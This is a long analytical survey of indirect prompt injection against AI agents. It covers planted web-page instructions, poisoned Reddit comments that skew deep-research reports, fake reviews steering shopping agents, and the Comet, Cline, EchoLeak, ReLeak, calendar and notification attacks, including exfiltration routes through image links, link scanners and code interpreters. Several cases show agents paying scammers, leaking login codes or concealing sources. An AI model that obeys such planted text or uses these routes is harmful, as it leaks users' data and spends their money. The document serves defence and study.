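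The text that remained included pranks, such as an invisible request that AI readers change their tone, and attempts to promote a business. Some sites told agents to keep out. One tried to lure them to a page that sends an endless stream of text, presumably to waste their resources. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands to delete the user's files, but judged the deletion commands unlikely to work. Most authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing jokes, and few used the more advanced methods that security researchers had published.

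Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for snapshot size, which can differ by as much as half. The rise may well be real, but it's weak evidence about the size of the threat.

### Cases from security companies

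Security companies can see attacks that an archive misses, but they also sell protection against them, so they have an interest in finding that attacks are common. Google has the opposite interest because it sells the agents. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, based its March 2026 report *Fooling AI Agents* on data collected by the company's own systems. The report gives percentages but not the number of pages behind them.

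Its main case is a page advertising military-style glasses, with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to tell an AI system that the advertisement had already passed review. The likely target was an automated checker at an advertising platform. The scammer apparently used many hiding methods in the hope that one would work. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has fooled a deployed ad checker.

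Twelve further cases range from a spa that wanted only positive reviews to pages that told agents to donate money or buy things. Across the telemetry, the most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction, at 14.2%. The second figure looks alarming because Unit 42 grades severity by what the instruction's author wanted. A comment telling an AI to delete its database is graded "critical", the top level, even if no agent that reads the page has a database to delete. Google saw similar commands but graded them differently, calling them unlikely to succeed.

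Unit 42 classifies 37.8% of its cases as visible plain text, while the browser check in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that only 5.1% of instances in page elements were visible. Different samples and definitions may explain part of this gap. Unit 42 counts small print in a page's footer as visible, whereas the paper's check can count pale or badly placed text as hidden.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers fewer sites in more depth, and describes activity closer to organised crime. One site posed as documentation for a Python package. Its operator filled the page with keywords so that it would appear high in searches for the package's name, and used structured data and off-screen text to tell agents that they could clear an error by buying a $3 licence. A programmer who opened the page would also see the payment options, so the scam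 could work on people too.

Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sealed test environment. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. We can't compare this directly with the 3.9% above, which is a share of runs, not models. But the planted text had a clear advantage here because it offered a plausible solution to the problem the agent was trying to solve, whereas a demand for random numbers is unrelated to any agent's task.

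Zscaler's claim of "measurable real-world impact" overstates the results of a sandbox test. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but the amounts were larger than the page requested, so the payments don't show that any agent paid. The low price may have been deliberate. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that such sums might be small enough to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit.

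The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present the fake site's address as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the researchers also gave them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in a test that included other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw only the fake page. An agent appears to be harder to fool when it can check a second source, especially the real site.

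One of Unit 42's cases, a page that tells agents to buy running shoes, looked isolated in March, but it also appears on Zscaler's list of ten sites linked to a single GitHub account. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more cases on live sites, which the security company found by searching for familiar trigger phrases. Forcepoint's researchers argue that templates shared across domains point to organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Shared wording is weaker evidence than a shared account, because people copy jokes and anti-AI notices from each other. But the shoe page's link to the GitHub account shows that someone was running several such pages together, which an archive scan that judges pages one by one could easily miss.

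### Site owners who plant instructions on purpose

Many site owners plant instructions because they have few other ways to keep AI systems out. The established method is robots.txt, a file of access rules for automated visitors, but visitors can ignore it, and agents based on language models don't obey it consistently. Adding a sentence to a page is free. An employer who asks AI applicants to include a telltale phrase doesn't harm people who write their own applications. Owners can also fairly say that nobody made the agent visit their own site.

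Some of these instructions help the visitor. Unit 42 opens its report with a note asking AI agents to treat the malicious examples as educational and not to follow them. Google found sites with instructions for AI tools to include extra context in their summaries, and Saxton found instructions in a software company's documentation for AI readers to fetch an index file first.

The main objection is that the owner usually can't tell whom the instruction will affect. In one of Unit 42's cases, a blog post about accessibility settings contains hidden text telling AI readers to print the word "cabbage" five million times. The author was probably targeting scrapers, but a disabled reader might use an assistant to read the same post. The owner can refuse to serve a page or set terms for its use, but has no authority over the visitor's computer. A command to delete files is therefore an attack, even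 if the owner meant it as a deterrent.

Sabotage also makes polite notices less useful. An agent can't verify an author's motives, so its developer has good reason to train it to ignore commands in web pages, and it may then ignore reasonable requests too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* calls for machine-readable access rules that sites can enforce, which would give site owners an alternative to these notices.

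In December 2026, a defence by Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider, went as far as asking an agent for information about its user. A developer's agent had been using the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when several services stopped returning normal answers. Some calls instead returned about 7 kilobytes of English text addressed to the agent, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The text asked for the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, task, instructions and tools. *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that it contained a threat to refuse the request if the agent didn't comply and a promise to unlock further requests if it did.

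The developer didn't send the data and checked whether someone had tampered with the connection. The server had a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain. A different program received the same text, but only when it identified itself exactly as the official tool did. These checks came from one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but the company then confirmed that it had sent the text.

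Alibaba Cloud said that an agent's high call rate had triggered a security measure meant to separate suspicious traffic from ordinary use. It promised to act in future only on conclusive evidence of abuse, and said that "countermeasure information will no longer be returned as prompts". There is no evidence that any agent supplied the data, and the company hasn't said whether it received any.

Alibaba had more right than most site owners to ask questions, because the developer was using its services and heavy automated traffic can be a sign of abuse. Ordinary websites also collect technical details from visitors' browsers to detect bots, but a browser wouldn't let a website read configuration files on the visitor's computer. An agent may be able to read anything its user can, so a request to the agent can get around that limit. If Alibaba needed to verify the developer, it could have shown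 the developer an error message and asked.

Its explanation also doesn't account for why the developer later got the same text from a single request, with no burst of traffic. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use might have had a lasting effect on the account or set-up. In any case, a scan of Common Crawl couldn't have found this text, because Alibaba's servers sent it only to requests that carried the tool's exact identifier.

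## How do reviews, comments and edits let an attacker write on someone else's page?

An attacker who puts up a new website has to get agents to visit it, which is hard when established sites fill the search results. The attacker can avoid this problem by posting on an established site instead. User-generated content is text that visitors or members add to a site run by someone else, so it appears on a page that may already rank well and have a good reputation. However, the attacker usually needs an account, and a moderator may delete the post. User-generated content accounted for only 1.8% of the planted instructions that researchers found in Common Crawl, but that figure doesn't measure how often agents open the pages containing them.

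Sites differ in what visitors can change. On append-only platforms, such as review sections and forums, visitors can add text but can't alter anyone else's. A new comment appears under the poster's username, often at the bottom of a long thread, where software that shortens pages may cut it off. On open-edit platforms, such as Wikipedia, visitors can rewrite the article itself, so an attacker can choose where the text goes, delete whatever contradicts it, and make it read as part of the article. But any other editor can undo the change just as easily, while a forum reader who spots a fake comment can only report it, vote it down or reply.

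### The same few pages

Deep-research agents split a user's question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches often return the same pages. A single comment on one of those pages could therefore reach many reports, even though the attacker can't see the searches or predict their wording.

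The researchers used 176 questions in 11 topics, such as cancelling Amazon Prime, finding brunch in Detroit and choosing a cryptocurrency. They chose topics where people value community advice and where someone could profit from manipulation, so the results don't represent web searches in general. They ran every question through three open-source systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), which all used Google results and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. They also tested OpenAI's and Google's commercial products with the same questions, but could see only the citations from those.

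Eight large platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, supplied 16.7% of the URLs that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. Reddit accounted for more than half of these URLs in each system. Google's Gemini Deep Research drew 12.1% of its citations from the eight platforms, but OpenAI Deep Research drew 0.4%, or three citations in 176 reports. A system may read pages that it doesn't cite, so the citation figures don't measure how much user-generated content either product retrieved.

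To measure how often a page comes back, the researchers define its recurrence for an agent *A* and a set of questions *Q*:

ρ_A(*u*; *Q*) = (1/|*Q*|) × Σ_{*q* ∈ *Q*} **1**[*u* ∈ R_A(*q*)]

Here *u* is the page, |*Q*| is the number of questions, and R_A(*q*) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question *q*. The bracketed term is 1 if the page is in that set and 0 otherwise, so ρ is the share of questions for which the agent retrieves the page. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba with a Dyson, so that video's recurrence is 1.

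The researchers count a page as recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two questions on the same topic, a low threshold. STORM retrieved 163 recurring user-generated pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. Of STORM's pages, 48 were about cancelling Xfinity, an American internet service, and only one was about weight-loss supplements, perhaps because those searches mostly return pages from health authorities. Many of the questions on each topic were rewordings of one another, so some repetition is expected. But real users also reword the same questions, which an attacker can exploit.

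### From retrieval to recommendation

To test an attack without publishing lies on the web, the researchers intercepted search results on their way to the agent. Their software added a sentence of about 13 words promoting an invented product or business, but only if the results included a target page. For each system and topic, the target was the user-generated page that the system had retrieved most often in runs without an attack. The software added the sentence to a search snippet of about 25 words, which is all these systems normally get of a Reddit thread because Reddit blocks them from loading the page.

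Zhang and colleagues recorded exposure and two further outcomes: citation, which means that the report cited the target page, and mention, which means that it named the invented product or business. They saw no mentions without exposure, so:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

| System | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Citation, if exposed | Mention, if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
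| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 100% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 72.5% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 60.0% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but those figures are the mention rates for exposed runs, shown in the last column. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports mentioned the invention. Mentions also measure success better than citations, because a report may cite a Reddit thread for someone else's comment. Co-STORM's 100% is mostly a result of its design, which adds every retrieved snippet directly to its evidence store.

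Altering three pages per topic raised STORM's overall mention rate from 37.1% to 45.8%, and altering every retrieved page from one subreddit (a Reddit community) or similar section of a site raised it to 51.4%. Results also varied by topic, with STORM naming a fake roadside-assistance company every time it was exposed to it but never naming a fake cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of an unknown coin.

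The test favours the attacker in some ways. A search engine shows only part of a page in a snippet, so a new comment at the bottom of a thread may never appear there, but the researchers' software added it to the snippet every time. They also chose targets from the agents' search logs and gave the model that wrote the planted text 80% of the questions on each topic.

In a second test, the researchers gave the agents full Reddit threads instead of short snippets and put about 130 words of planted text at the very end, the worst position for an attacker. With three target pages per topic, Co-STORM's reports named the invention in 18.8% of all runs and 52.5% of exposed runs, STORM's in 30.7% and 40.6%, and OmniThink's in 18.3% and 29.7%. The planted text made up at most 3.9% of what the agents retrieved, so the attack doesn't depend on filling a third of a short snippet.

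### Supplements, and claims that command nothing

After an early version of the paper attracted press coverage, moderators of Reddit communities about supplements said people were already trying such attacks there. The researchers then took 460 questions from posts in these communities, mostly about substances with little evidence behind them, and tried to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that doesn't exist. The planted text was a short anecdote about switching to this compound from the substance the user had asked about. Co-STORM received the text in 99 runs (21.5%), cited it in 97 and named the compound in 46, which is 10% of all runs and 46.5% of the runs in which it received the text.

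In one published example, the report says "some" users had switched to the fake compound. There was only one such user, whom the researchers had invented. Someone reading the thread would see a single comment from a stranger, but the report presents it as a small trend, with a citation.

The anecdote contains no instructions for an agent. Another planted text encourages people to choose a restaurant, but it is written for diners, as any advertisement is. The planted texts make false claims, so the attack is strictly a case of what Qu and colleagues call judgment manipulation, not prompt injection. The agent's mistake is to give one anonymous comment too much weight.

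A false claim is also less flexible than an instruction. It can make an agent recommend the wrong supplement, but it can't easily make the agent open the user's mailbox. The harm depends on which decisions the user has left to the agent. Many attacks combine the two, for example by inventing a product recall and then telling the agent to cancel the order.

### Three defences

The simplest defence is to drop user-generated content from the search results. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by blocking the eight platforms, which stops any attack that relies on them. By their own measures, the reports got only slightly worse. The average quality score, which another model assigned on a five-point scale, fell from 4.30 to 4.26. Reports became about 6% shorter and had two fewer citations on average, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

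The paper nevertheless concludes that blocking makes reports worse. It argues that the quality score mostly measures how well a report is written and that the variety measure misses what is distinctive about first-hand accounts. This is plausible, since a company's own website is a poor place to learn how hard it is to cancel. But the measurements don't confirm it, and the loss might be larger or smaller for the other two systems. Blocking eight platforms also leaves smaller forums open. Several published reports cite Xfinity's customer forum, which wasn't one of the eight.

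Another option is to screen each text before the agent uses it. Having a language model check only the user-generated results would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, but the researchers don't report how many planted texts it would catch. They also tested filters that need less computation, based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text. These filters can catch attacks made of near-gibberish, but the planted snippets were more fluent than real posts, so the filters would have discarded the real posts first. The best of the three methods they tried scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

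The last defence is to check the finished report for signs of manipulation. The researchers compared each successfully attacked report with a clean report on the same question and got average similarity scores of 0.86 to 0.89. Clean reports on different questions within a topic scored 0.72 to 0.80 against each other. The researchers conclude that an attacked report doesn't stand out, but this is weak evidence, because two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different ones. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between two clean reports on the same question. In practice, a defender wouldn't know which report was clean.

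### Reviews that agents shop by

Product reviews can make an agent take actions, not just affect what it writes. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTVIGIL*, demonstrated this early on with a tool that repeatedly rewrites attack text and keeps the versions that work best. On a private copy of an online shop, they used an ordinary customer account to post attack text in a review of a screen protector. The user asked the agent to list the reviewers who had praised the product's fingerprint resistance, which required reading the reviews. The agent then visited a web address the attacker had chosen. The paper gives no success rate for this case. On unseen tasks from a separate benchmark of web agents, the tool's text succeeded 59% of the time against GPT-4o and 42% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which newer models have long since replaced.

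*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) reports a larger test, using a new benchmark called StakeBench. All 13 of its indirect attacks use product reviews in a simulated shop with a working checkout. The researchers ran them across 12 product categories, three times each, on two web agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse. Each agent used either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025. On NanoBrowser, attacks succeeded in 41.7% of runs with GPT-5 and 68.6% with Gemini. On BrowserUse, the rates were nearly equal, at 53.0% and 53.9%.

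StakeBench groups attacks by whom they harm. Attacks aimed at sellers, such as making the agent cancel an order, succeeded most often, in 60.0% of runs with NanoBrowser and 56.7% with BrowserUse. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded about half the time with both, but disrupted the user's task in fewer than 19% of runs, so a user who checked only that the shopping was done would miss many of these attacks. Many planted reviews also harmed the shop itself by impersonating its official notices.

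The overall rates hide large differences between goals. Each percentage here comes from 36 runs:

| What the attacker wanted | Mainly harmed | NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | NanoBrowser, Gemini | BrowserUse, GPT-5 | BrowserUse, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased product assessment | Seller | 100% | 94.4% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Purchase of a different product | User | 83.3% | 63.9% | 100% | 63.9% |
| Cancellation over a fake safety alert | Seller | 97.2% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 63.9% |
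| A hostile review posted by the agent | Seller | 38.9% | 61.1% | 5.6% | 58.3% |
| The user's personal details in a public review | User | 0% | 44.4% | 0% | 27.8% |

GPT-5 never posted the user's personal details, but it usually bought the product that the attacker recommended. In the purchase tests, the user had said that the agent could buy something else if the reviews favoured it. The attacker could therefore use a planted review to exploit discretion that the user had given the agent, whereas a shopper would not ask an agent to post their address in a review.

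A further experiment with the purchase attack supports this explanation. When the attacker's product was in the same category as the one the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 70.8% of BrowserUse runs and 79.2% of NanoBrowser runs. When it was in a different category, the success rates fell to 30.6% and 27.8%, respectively. Agents seem easiest to mislead when the attacker's goal closely resembles the user's.

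A low attack success rate doesn't always mean the agent handled the attack well. In the hostile-review attack, the user asked the agent to write a review based on recent comments, one of which claimed the product was contaminated. BrowserUse with GPT-5 posted the hostile review in only 5.6% of runs but failed to complete the user's task properly in 80.6%.

Attackers also choose the star rating that goes with a review. In a test of one cancellation attack, using a rating that contradicted the planted review lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 55.6% to 19.4%, but the rate against Gemini stayed at 86.1%. This suggests that GPT-5 sometimes checks the review against the rating, but an attacker can choose a rating that matches.

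Agents sometimes failed before they reached the planted review, which gave users some protection. One purchase attack on BrowserUse succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started at the shop's home page and in 97.2% when it started at the planted review. The researchers attribute the gap to these early failures. A more capable agent might therefore reach the review more often, even if it were no more likely to follow the instructions in it.

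Wang and colleagues also tried a false claim with no command, this time in a seller's product image. They added fake bestseller badges to the least popular of three packs of Diet Pepsi. Over 30 runs per condition, BrowserUse with GPT-5 chose that pack 76.7% of the time, up from 10% without the badges. When the pack also had a low star rating, the figure was 23.3%.

GPT-5 judged the main benchmark's results and also powered some of the agents, which could bias the results. Human reviewers checked half of the runs and agreed with GPT-5's verdicts on attack success 90.7% of the time, so judging errors probably don't explain the larger gaps.

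### A Reddit comment and the Comet browser

An agent built into a browser may be able to use every site where the user is logged in. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* how a Reddit comment could exploit this access in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days of their report.

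In the demonstration, the planted instruction was behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. When the user opened the thread and asked Comet to summarise it, Comet read the comment and followed the instruction. It looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and requested a one-time login code. Then it opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the code, and posted the address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment. With those, the attacker could take over the Perplexity account.

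The attacker didn't need a server to collect the stolen data, because the agent posted it in the same Reddit comment thread that contained the instructions. Reddit accepts replies from any logged-in user, and the agent was acting as one. The agent didn't need access to Gmail or the ability to post in order to summarise a web page, and removing either would have stopped this attack even if the model still followed the comment.

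Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. Brave's test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked. Brave published the details a week later, then found that similar attacks were still possible and reported the problem again. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers keep the user's request separate from page content, check each proposed action against that request, and ask the user before doing anything sensitive. They also recommend keeping agent features separate from ordinary browsing, so users can't switch them on by accident.

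### An issue on Cline's public repository

Public code repositories usually let anyone open an issue, which is a post reporting a bug or requesting a feature. In December 2025, Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, set up an agent to sort the issues on its repository. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent would read an issue from any GitHub user and could run shell commands, which can start almost any program on the machine.

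The agent had only limited permissions on the repository, but it shared a cache with the process that built Cline's nightly releases, which had the credentials to publish new versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly build to use them, and steal the credentials. Security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*) tested the first step, getting control of the agent, on a copy of the repository. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and Khan got it to run his code by putting an instruction in an issue's title. This worked in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made.

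Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no useful response to several messages. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent about half an hour later. Cline also tried to replace its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' machines. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data.

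Nobody has proved that the thief got in through an issue. Khan calls it the most obvious path but says the route is unclear. The evidence for it is circumstantial. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an account called "glthub-actions", a near-copy of a GitHub name, opened and closed several test issues in a period ending on 31 January. Between 31 January and 3 February, nightly builds failed in a way that Khan associates with a poisoned cache.

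Cline has since stopped using the shared cache in its release process. It has also replaced the command-line tool's long-lived publishing credentials with a system that ties each release to a specific build. Any future agents that handle issues will have read-only access and no shell. The company fairly compares its original set-up to giving every GitHub user access to the shell.

In April 2026, SecurityWeek reported that researchers had hijacked other coding agents, from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, through issues, comments and the titles of proposed code changes. Levi's *GitLost* describes a public issue that exposed private repositories.

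### Can moderators remove it in time?

Deleting a planted comment doesn't help users whose agents have already read it. Moderators have more time to protect agents that rely on search engines, because a new comment takes time to enter the search index. If indexing takes three days and a moderator deletes the comment after two, those agents may never see it. A comment deleted after ten days would have been available to them for a week, and the search engine may keep showing the old text for a while after the deletion.

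Moderators had no such head start with Comet, because it read the live page. They had even less time with Cline's agent, which ran as soon as somebody opened an issue. An attacker could close the issue a minute later and leave little for a maintainer to notice. For agents like this, moderation has to happen before the agent reads the text, for example by having a maintainer approve issues from strangers.

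Moderators also have to recognise the text as planted. A comment that tells AI readers to open Gmail is obviously out of place once someone reveals it, but a false recommendation looks like any other opinion. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long their planted comments would survive on a real site, but they cite a case on Chinese Wikipedia in which one editor's hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade. They also cite a study of Reddit that found much more community moderation in well-organised communities, while others consistently upvoted dubious content.

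An attacker can avoid the stricter communities but still has to choose pages that agents retrieve. Moderators could use the recurrence measure too. If a few dozen threads supply most of what agents read about a topic, a site could hold new comments on those threads for review and leave the other threads open.

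## Why is a private inbox open to attackers?

Companies accept email from strangers so that they can receive job applications, invoices and first enquiries. When a company connects an assistant to its email, the assistant may read text from almost anyone alongside documents that outsiders were never meant to see.

### How a stranger's email reaches the assistant

Suppose a stranger emails an accountant whose LLM assistant can search the firm's mail and files. The mail server checks where the message came from and looks for signs of spam or malware. An email containing only plain text about office procedures has no attachment to scan, so it will probably reach the inbox.

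The mail system then adds the message to a search index. Assistants often use an index of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about. Software divides a long message into chunks and computes an embedding for each one. It can do this before the accountant opens the message, because "unread" is only a marker for the person using the mailbox.

A week later, the accountant asks the assistant how much parental leave the firm offers. The software computes an embedding for the question too, and compares it with the ones in the index. A common measure is cosine similarity:

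similarity(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

Here *q* is the embedding of the question and *c* is the embedding of a chunk. The top of the fraction is the two lists multiplied number by number and added up, and the bottom corrects for their lengths. Passages about the same thing get a score close to 1. The software puts the highest-scoring chunks into the context window along with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

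One chunk may come from the staff handbook, another from a confidential letter about a colleague's leave, and a third from the stranger's email, if it discusses leave. The access controls have worked correctly, because the accountant is allowed to read all three, but they don't separate what the firm wrote from what a stranger sent.

This kind of attack is called zero-click because the victim doesn't have to open the message or click on anything, though they do have to use the assistant. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of one such attack, assumes an employee who at least occasionally asks the assistant for a summary of recent mail or for information about a project. Never opening mail from strangers doesn't protect someone unless they also delete it before the assistant finds it.

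An unread email can also wait. If each question has a chance *e* of retrieving it, the chance that at least one of *n* questions does so is:

P(exposure) = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* were 2%, a number invented for illustration, an employee who asked 50 questions would have a 64% chance of exposure. Real questions aren't independent, since people repeatedly ask about the same few projects, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. But the attacker can improve the odds by waiting for more questions or sending a second email.

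### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, discovered the flaw, and Ravia (2025) gives their account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

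Only people inside a company can use its Copilot, but any outsider could start the attack by sending an email from any address. As far as Ravia knows, neither an administrator's settings nor a user's caution would have prevented it.

The email still had to come up in a search. Copilot looks for relevant material in the user's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. An email about one subject would match only questions close to that subject, so the researchers wrote one long email with sections on many ordinary workplace topics, such as onboarding and leave, and put the instructions in every section. They didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but Copilot still retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, so we can't tell from EchoLeak how long a real attacker would have had to wait.

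Once the email was in the context window, the attacker could get at anything else there, including earlier parts of the conversation, files and messages that Copilot had fetched, and details loaded at the start, such as the names of the user and the organisation. In the planted text, the attacker told the model to choose the most sensitive item. Reddy and Gujral describe the email as making Copilot open internal files, but Ravia describes it as drawing on material already in the context. On Ravia's account, how much an attacker gets depends on what the user was asking about, so a question about the canteen menu might expose very little.

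Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the researchers made its answer include an image whose web address contained the stolen text. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, so whoever runs the server at that address can read the text in the server's log.

The attack got past several of Microsoft's defences. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but it missed this email, which read like a message to an employee. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but didn't recognise every way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Teams service that would fetch content from elsewhere. Aim's first version needed the user to click a link, and another needed the user to accept an invitation to a SharePoint site, but the final version needed neither. The email also told Copilot not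 to mention it, so Copilot didn't list it as a source, and the user might have noticed only what looked like a broken image.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft did some initial work in April and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public advisory followed on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack and said no customers were affected.

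Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the "first real-world" exploit of its kind. That is fair in that the attack worked on a product thousands of companies were using, with Microsoft's defences switched on. Greshake and colleagues had shown a mail assistant following planted text two years earlier, but in a mock application. But the only people known to have carried out EchoLeak are the researchers who found it.

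Ravia thinks the most telling sign of the attack was that an email from outside referred to information beyond the email itself. He calls the result an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text gets the model to use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. It's a version of the confused deputy problem, since an attacker who has no access uses Copilot's. Defenders can't simply forbid outside text from leading the model to inside data, because customers often write in to ask for things that only the company's files contain, such as a delivery date or a price list, and a useful assistant has to look those up. The rule has to depend on whether the user asked for the lookup and on who will receive the answer. Aim also sells a product that guards against scope violations, so it has a commercial interest in the category.

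### ReLeak

Cato Networks, another security company, bought Aim in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 the same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as ways to turn emails into data theft, so they arrive in mail from outside, as EchoLeak did. According to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft Through Emails* (Tamilselvan, 2026), Copilot retrieved the attacker's message in all three while answering a legitimate question. The recipient didn't have to open the message, and Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions failed to stop any of the three attacks.

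The attacks differed in how the data got out:

| What carried the data | When it left | Catalogue number | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's answer | When the browser displayed the answer | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |
| A link in a file that Copilot had created | One to eight minutes after the conversation ended | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| A program that Copilot ran | While the program was running | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |

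The first resembles EchoLeak. The browser's list of approved image addresses applied only to requests from the browser itself. The browser sent its request to a trusted Microsoft service, which then contacted an outside server. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, identifies the service as Bing. Cato confirmed the leak when confidential text from an internal email appeared in the outside server's log.

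In the second attack, Copilot saved a file to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services, with the stolen data inside a link. A Microsoft background process then visited the link without anyone having to open the file. The researchers thought the timing and form of the requests fitted an automated link checker. If they're right, a scanner meant to protect users from dangerous links delivered the data to the attacker. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

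The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. Cato's code sent data from the interpreter straight to an outside server, although Microsoft describes the interpreter as isolated from the network in both directions. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the slowest fix took roughly three to three and a half months. The company knows of no affected customers. Faisal quotes its verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security, so we'd expect it to criticize Microsoft's own protections, but the record supports the complaint in one respect. The patches described in these reports mostly block ways of getting data out. After each patch, a stranger could still write to the inbox, and Copilot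 could still retrieve the message.

Microsoft could defend blocking the exits, the last step in the four-step chain, on the grounds that nobody can reliably prevent the third step, where the model follows planted text. But the list of exits grows with the product. Copilot needs to create files and run code to be useful, and each of those abilities gave the researchers a new exit. Tamilselvan adds that a restriction on the browser has no effect on a document scanner, so somebody has to check every service that handles the assistant's output.

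### Calendar invitations

Calendar invitations reach an assistant more easily than email does, because the attacker doesn't have to guess what subject the user will ask about. When a user asks what's on this week, the assistant fetches events by date, including a stranger's invitation for Thursday as well as the user's dentist appointment.

Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated this against Google's Gemini in *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025). They put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation, sent it to the victim, and waited for the victim to ask Gemini about upcoming events. Their 14 attack scenarios included deleting calendar events, starting a video call, taking information from the victim's email, and operating a boiler and window shutters through Google's smart-home system. Some of the instructions took effect only after the victim's next message, which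 could be a simple thank-you. This made the cause harder to spot, because the victim had moved on from the calendar question.

The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. This figure reflects their own assessment of severity and likelihood, not an attack success rate. They told Google in February 2025, and Google added protections before the researchers published in August.

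The account's invitation setting determines what a stranger can put on the calendar by default. Even if that setting keeps strangers' invitations off the calendar, an assistant that also reads mail may find them in the inbox.

### Phone notifications

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair worked on the calendar attacks, also developed a 2026 attack through Android phone notifications. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in June, in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, that attackers could use these notifications to take over Gemini.

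A notification usually shows the sender's name and the first lines of a message. The phone displays it before the user has opened the app, so an assistant with access to notifications may read a stranger's text as soon as the user asks what has come in. The attacker has much less room than in an email, but doesn't need to match a topic, because the assistant is looking for the newest messages. The attacker also has less time, because a notification disappears when the user dismisses it, while an email can stay searchable for years.

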